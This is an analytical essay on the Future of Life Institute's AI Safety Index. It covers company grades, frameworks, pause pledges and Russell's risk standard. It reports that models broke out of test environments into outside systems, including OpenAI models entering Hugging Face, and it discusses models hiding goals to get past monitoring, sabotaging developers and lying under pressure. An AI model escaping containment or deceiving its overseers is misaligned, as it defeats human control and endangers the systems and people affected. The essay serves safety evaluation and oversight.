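All eight averages in this domain are consistent with just three reviewers, the minimum. OpenAI's 1.77 could be the average of a C+, a C and a D, or of a B+, a C and an F. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also fell by about 0.4 each, so some of OpenAI's drop was probably not due to anything OpenAI did. One very harsh grade could account for most of the rest.

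### DeepSeek's rise and the correction for Chinese regulation

DeepSeek's overall score rose from 0.37 to 1.02, the largest gain of any company, and its grade rose from an F to a D. Information sharing contributed 0.29 to the gain, risk assessment 0.17, current harms 0.14 and safety frameworks 0.09, while governance reduced it by 0.04.

DeepSeek's gain in risk assessment is very hard to justify. The grading sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud on all six indicators, from dangerous capability evaluations to bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). On the grading scale, an F means there is "no credible assessment" and a D means assessments are "fragmented", yet both companies got exactly a D. In the same report, the Future of Life Institute advised both to start publishing "basic model evaluations" and a safety framework. Neither had a framework, but both scored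 0.55 in the safety frameworks domain, so at least one reviewer gave them more than an F. With zeros in these two domains, DeepSeek's overall score would have been 0.76, a D-.

The improvement in current harms is partly due to the change of tests, which removed DeepSeek R1's very bad result on the Cisco test. R1 also did badly on parts of the replacement, where lower scores are better, with 90.1 on attacks against AI agents and 100 on refusing dangerous virology questions. Its average of 62.9 was still slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 67.8.

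DeepSeek's grade for information sharing rose from an F to a C-, though its behaviour changed only a little. One of its researchers, Chen Deli, warned at a state-backed conference that AI could be dangerous for society and jobs. The company also helped draft a national standard on the security of generative AI, which does not mention frontier risks.

The notes on Chinese regulation probably explain more. FLI added them to correct the July edition's Western focus. They show reviewers which rules in each domain are binding, voluntary or only drafts. Reviewers praised China's binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. China has no system for protecting AI whistleblowers, and the governance scores of DeepSeek and Z.ai both fell.

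Giving credit for legal duties is fair if the index measures how safe a company's products are, since a label on AI output is equally useful whether or not the law requires it. But the sheets sometimes use a law as proof that companies comply with it. They mark all three Chinese companies as watermarking their output by citing the national standard, without showing that anyone checked the output, whereas for Google they describe a specific working tool. The Chinese companies have strong reasons to comply, because they risk fines or losing their licences, but checking their output would have provided better evidence.

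The notes also contain no support for the D in risk assessment. According to the notes, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, and a Shenzhen rule on high-risk AI does not apply to any of the three companies.

Z.ai's gain of 0.50 is somewhat better supported. The company told FLI that outside evaluators could publish their findings after a model's release without asking permission, that it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had rehearsed its response to an emergency. FLI cannot verify these answers, but they describe specific practices, and DeepSeek offered nothing comparable.

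### Anthropic's two steps back

FLI named two ways in which Anthropic had got worse. The first was that it reported no human uplift trial for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by then its flagship and so the model the index graded. In July, Anthropic had been the only company to report such a trial, and now no company did. Anthropic had decided that Sonnet 4.5 was not "notably more capable" than its predecessors and did not need a full assessment.

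Anthropic's grade for risk assessment nevertheless rose from C+ to B, partly for good reasons. Its report on Sonnet 4.5 had about 65 pages on misalignment, including an attempt to check from the model's internal workings whether its good behaviour was genuine. Two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested early versions. But losing the uplift trial should have counted against the grade, and the new scale probably hid that effect.

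The second step back concerned privacy. Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on a user's conversations only if the user agreed or the conversation had been flagged for breaking the company's rules. It then began training on conversations from its consumer plans unless users opted out. All eight companies in the index now trained on user data by default. Anthropic's current harms score fell from 2.8 to 2.43, one of the clearest cases in the December edition of a company's own decision lowering its score.

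### The xAI and Meta frameworks

xAI's framework from August 2025 has something most others lack, which is numbers. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The second limit is extremely weak. Grok 4 scored 41.7 on MASK in the grading sheets and would pass, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.9. The framework also does not say what happens if a model exceeds a limit, and it argues that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. A D+ seems about right.

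Meta's framework starts from specific catastrophes and works backwards to what a model would need to do to cause them. Meta will not release a model that significantly helps bring one about, and will stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" one. Reviewers liked this structure but thought the trigger was too high. A model that makes an attack much easier doesn't "uniquely enable" it if there are other ways to carry it out. Meta also didn't say which leaders would make the decision. It also got a D+, slightly ahead of xAI.

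### Could anyone meet Russell's standard?

FLI's Max Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "jarring" that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely. Stuart Russell wants proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. In comments published by FLI, he said companies instead admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three.

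No developer could supply this proof today, and experience alone certainly can't provide it. If a system runs for N years without a failure, that shows with 95% confidence only that the annual risk is below about 3/N. Showing that the annual risk is below one in a hundred million would take about 300 million years without a failure. Running many copies of a model at once would not help much, because they would share the same flaws.

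Nuclear engineers face the same problem and solve it by estimating how often each part fails and combining the estimates. Four independent safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred would all fail together one time in a hundred million. An AI developer could try the same calculation with safety training, monitoring, restricted access and human review. But these safeguards may not be independent, because a model that has learned to hide its goals might get past several of them for the same reason. If there is even a one in a thousand chance each year of a flaw that defeats all four, the total risk is at least 100,000 times Russell's limit.

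His number is also disputable as a comparison with nuclear power, because US regulators use a benchmark of about one in ten thousand a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. A stricter limit for AI makes sense if losing control could kill everyone, but that argument relies more on the size of the harm than on the nuclear precedent.

Russell's demand still helps show how far companies are from demonstrating that they could control such systems. FLI found no company whose public plan quantified the risk of losing control, so companies could not show a risk of one in a thousand either. The demand is best understood as an argument against building these systems until someone can calculate that risk. FLI leaves room for companies to take that position, since it asks them either to present a credible plan or to make clear that they do not intend to build AGI or superintelligence. Russell's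 number is not in the grading scale, and the grades did not depend on it.

### Marks for agreeing with FLI

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern FLI itself: whether a company answered its survey, and whether it endorsed the superintelligence statement. The survey is easier to defend because answering it shares information, which endorsing a ban does not. Even if a signature publicly commits a company to restraint, as FLI argues, that has little to do with openness. A company can be completely open about its risks and still oppose FLI's policy.

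The effect on scores depends on how reviewers weight the indicators. If a reviewer weights all ten equally, moving one of them from an F to an A adds 0.4 to the domain score and just under 0.07 to the overall score. Moving both adds 0.13 to the overall score. A reviewer could also give the statement no weight, or enough weight to decide most of the domain grade.

A change of 0.07 would not alter the order of the top three, but with equal weights it could have raised Anthropic to a B- if the company's leaders had signed.

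Anthropic's score of 3.74 suggests that reviewers gave the statement very little weight. Six of its employees had signed, but none of its leaders had. If reviewers had counted that as an F and weighted all ten indicators equally, the other nine would have needed to average 4.16, better than an A, to produce that score. The Chinese companies' scores also suggest that the statement counted for little. Z.ai scored only 0.18 more for information sharing than DeepSeek, even though Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while DeepSeek did neither.

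The survey probably had more influence through the evidence it supplied to other domains, such as the details of Google's whistleblowing policy. FLI would lose little by removing both indicators, and readers would have one less easy reason to distrust the grades.

### How the companies responded

xAI's reply to Reuters was "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated message. It says nothing about the grades, and xAI had taken the index seriously enough to fill in the survey.

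One of the survey answers contradicts FLI's account. FLI wrote in its grading sheet that Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy "according to the Company Survey". But in the survey, Google had selected the option for a public policy, gave a link to its code of conduct and mentioned several internal policies. FLI had good grounds to decide that a code of conduct is not a full policy, but it should have presented this as its own judgement. Anthropic said that it expected to publish more about its policy soon. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not return the survey.

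## January to December 2026: what the companies did and how the grades held up

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. FLI added the ninth company, France's Mistral, so that the index would cover Europe.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Overall | Change since December |
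|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | **C+ (2.66)** | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | **C (2.28)** | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | **C (2.01)** | -0.07 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | **D+ (1.32)** | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | **D- (0.88)** | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | **D- (0.87)** | -0.11 |
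| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | **F (0.65)** | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | **F (0.47)** | -0.55 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | **F (0.33)** | new |

The top three companies kept their order, and their scores hardly changed. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3. The panel had lost two reviewers and gained one since December, so differences this small mean very little.

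The changes lower in the ranking were larger. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework and answering the survey, which it had not done for either 2025 edition. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, did not return the survey and got lower grades in four of the six domains. FLI found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

DeepSeek lost 0.55 points, most of the 0.65 it had gained in December. Reviewers had given it a D for risk assessment even though its grading sheet showed no evidence of testing. That D became an F, and so did Alibaba Cloud's. This makes lenient grading a more likely explanation for DeepSeek's December gain than anything the company did.

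Existential safety was again the weakest domain. The highest grade was a D+, given to Anthropic and OpenAI, which only matches Anthropic's grade from the first edition in 2024. FLI's summary states that no company "exceeds C-", which is true but could suggest that one received a C-.

FLI added two indicators to the current harms category, one on serious safety incidents and one on military use. The first fills a gap from December, when OpenAI's grade fell after reports of suicides that no indicator covered. The military use indicator had little visible effect. Anthropic's grade for current harms rose from C+ to B- even though reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

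Mistral objected to its last place, arguing in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, since their customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. The complaint has some basis, because one indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing safety training, which is very hard to do after releasing the weights. But a company can publish a safety framework whether or not it releases its weights, and Mistral got an F there too. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release weights, and all three scored higher.

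### What became of the 2025 recommendations

Progress on whistleblowing was uneven. FLI was still asking the three Chinese companies to establish and publish a whistleblowing policy. It considered Meta's policy reasonable in quality but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains public rules for one type of complaint, about breaches of the framework. Staff can report anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the board gets quarterly updates.

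The index can't be credited with those rules. Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to those in its previous policy. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, also requires the largest ones to offer an anonymous reporting channel and to update their directors every quarter.

FLI had also asked for measurable thresholds in safety frameworks, and in July 2026 it repeated the request to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic comes closest to a number in its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and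 doubling the pace would make it 81-fold.

Applying even this threshold takes a lot of judgement, because someone has to decide how much of a speed-up is due to AI. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons have no comparable numbers.

Anthropic (2026) gave a good reason for this difficulty when it rewrote the policy in February. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. A precise threshold is only useful with a test that measures the danger, and biology may not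 have one yet.

That trial also complicates the finding, reported in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), that none of the nine companies runs human uplift trials. Anthropic had at least supported related work, though perhaps not on the model that reviewers graded.

Google DeepMind made its framework stricter but not much more numerical. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" to catch less extreme risks sooner. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups.

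Lawmakers probably prompted much of the new paperwork, and the index cannot be credited with steps that the law required. Anthropic notes that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice have started to require developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code.

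FLI's Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed out that more than half the companies had answered it. But the share had fallen from five of eight in December 2025 to five of nine in July 2026. Meta had joined the respondents and xAI had dropped out.

FLI ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because a variety of outside groups tested its models. FLI was still asking Google DeepMind for an independent audit and Meta for a way to audit its framework. It also improved its survey by asking about evaluators' financial ties to the companies, since a tester who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient.

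Anthropic now has detailed rules for outside review of its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Reviewers see almost everything, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements. But a review is compulsory only if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge it. In February, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require a review. Since April, the trust that oversees Anthropic has also been able to request one.

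FLI's last main request was for a first plan for controlling AGI, "however imperfect". Anthropic's new policy arguably counts. It lists dangerous capabilities and describes what Anthropic plans to do and what the industry should do about each one. For example, once models have enough access to sabotage their developers' work, a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not do so. Anthropic expects this argument to combine restricted access, monitoring, and tests of whether the model could or would deceive people. It also plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour.

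This is more of a plan than the essays and blog posts that reviewers had in 2025. But Anthropic states that it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced, and many of the goals are not firm commitments. Reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate" and objected that "detection is not prevention". That objection is a bit too simple. Detection prevents harm if someone acts on it in time, so it matters whether a company would stop.

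### The weakened pledges to pause

FLI's most important new finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic's documents clearly support this. Williams and Freund confirm in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Both promises apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

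Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. FLI's Sabina Nong told Krishan that Anthropic would now consider pausing only if its competitors did the same. That is slightly unfair, because the promise about a clear lead doesn't require competitors to do anything. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

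Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also blames slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements alone. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

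These are serious reasons, but Anthropic could have foreseen the competition just as easily in 2023, when it made the pledge. The company had hoped the original policy would force it to build safeguards in time and push rivals to do the same. A pledge that depends on what rivals do is much less effective at this, because each company can wait for another to go first. The new policy partly compensates by requiring more openness. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the existing risk, its board and trust must both approve.

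The case against OpenAI is weaker. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that month. The clause already applied during both 2025 editions of the index, so keeping it was not a further retreat.

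Nong said that Google DeepMind and Meta had both "voided those commitments entirely". If so, Google DeepMind dropped its pledge while tightening other parts of its framework.

The retreat, FLI's main criticism, barely shows in the grades. Reviewers wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but between December and July the safety frameworks grade rose for Anthropic and Meta, stayed the same for OpenAI and fell only for Google DeepMind. A framework can gain marks for detail and governance even if the company drops its most important promise.

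Some of the same companies now say they support a coordinated pause. FLI points out that their proposals require companies in several countries, including the US and China, to stop together, and don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026), more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to slow down.

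FLI's view of Anthropic became much harsher in November. Its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the company for trying to build AI that improves itself. On the same day, Tegmark signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of quietly weakening its pledges. The Center for AI Safety, whose benchmarks the index uses, also signed.

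These statements are consistent with the ranking, since a company can be the best of nine and still be unsafe. They also make it hard to argue that FLI favours Anthropic because of Jaan Tallinn's investment. But they create a risk of bias against Anthropic in the next edition, because FLI staff will be compiling evidence on a company that FLI has publicly condemned. On 4 December, FLI's website still listed the July edition as its most recent.

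### Do other ratings agree?

SaferAI rates only the quality of published safety frameworks. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first and OpenAI second, as they did in the index. But SaferAI placed Meta third, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. FLI's reviewers put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta in December, after Google DeepMind had updated its framework.

The agreement at the top is weak confirmation because the two ratings are not independent. FLI's reviewers used SaferAI's work in both 2025 editions, and for the 2026 edition SaferAI also gave FLI the evidence behind its ratings. Both organisations also read the same company documents, so a company that writes good documents would do well in both ratings.

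Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how openly developers document their models, so it is closer to FLI's information sharing domain than to the overall grade. A very open company could still build dangerous models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that transparency declined across the industry in 2025. FLI's average for information sharing rose between its two 2025 editions, but only because of DeepSeek and Z.ai. The average for the other five companies, all American, fell by 0.19. That fall is consistent with the decline Stanford reported, although part of it could be due to FLI moving its lobbying indicator into this domain.

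### The 2026 incidents and delays

Events after 3 June are a better test of the grades, because reviewers could not have known about them. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to FLI's newsletter, OpenAI didn't notice for several days. Anthropic disclosed four cases of its models entering outside systems during tests in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar cases.

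These are the four highest-ranked companies in the index. The number of incidents a company discloses depends on how many tests it runs, how often they go wrong, how many failures it notices and how many it reports, so the incidents alone don't show that the ranking should be reversed.

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral could have disclosed no incidents because they are safer, because they test less or because they report less. Their low grades for risk assessment make the first explanation the least likely. A company that runs no such tests has nothing to disclose, and one whose tests go wrong more often can still disclose fewer incidents. Suppose one company runs 1,000 tests, 1% go wrong, and it notices 80% of the failures and reports all of those. It will disclose eight incidents. If another runs 100 tests, 5% go wrong, and it notices 20% of the failures and reports half of those, it will disclose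 half an incident on average.

The incidents are better evidence about how high or low the grades should have been overall than about how the companies should have ranked. Four leading companies failed to keep models inside their test environments, and at least one was slow to find out. That supports the reviewers' low opinion of internal controls, though a break-in during a test is very far from a loss of control that threatens humanity.

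Two later decisions reflect better on the companies. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests. This suggests that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release, although outsiders can't check what standard a model must meet or how often OpenAI releases models that fail.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic didn't wait for its competitors to do the same, so dropping the pledge hasn't stopped it from acting alone. But the delay was voluntary and short. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
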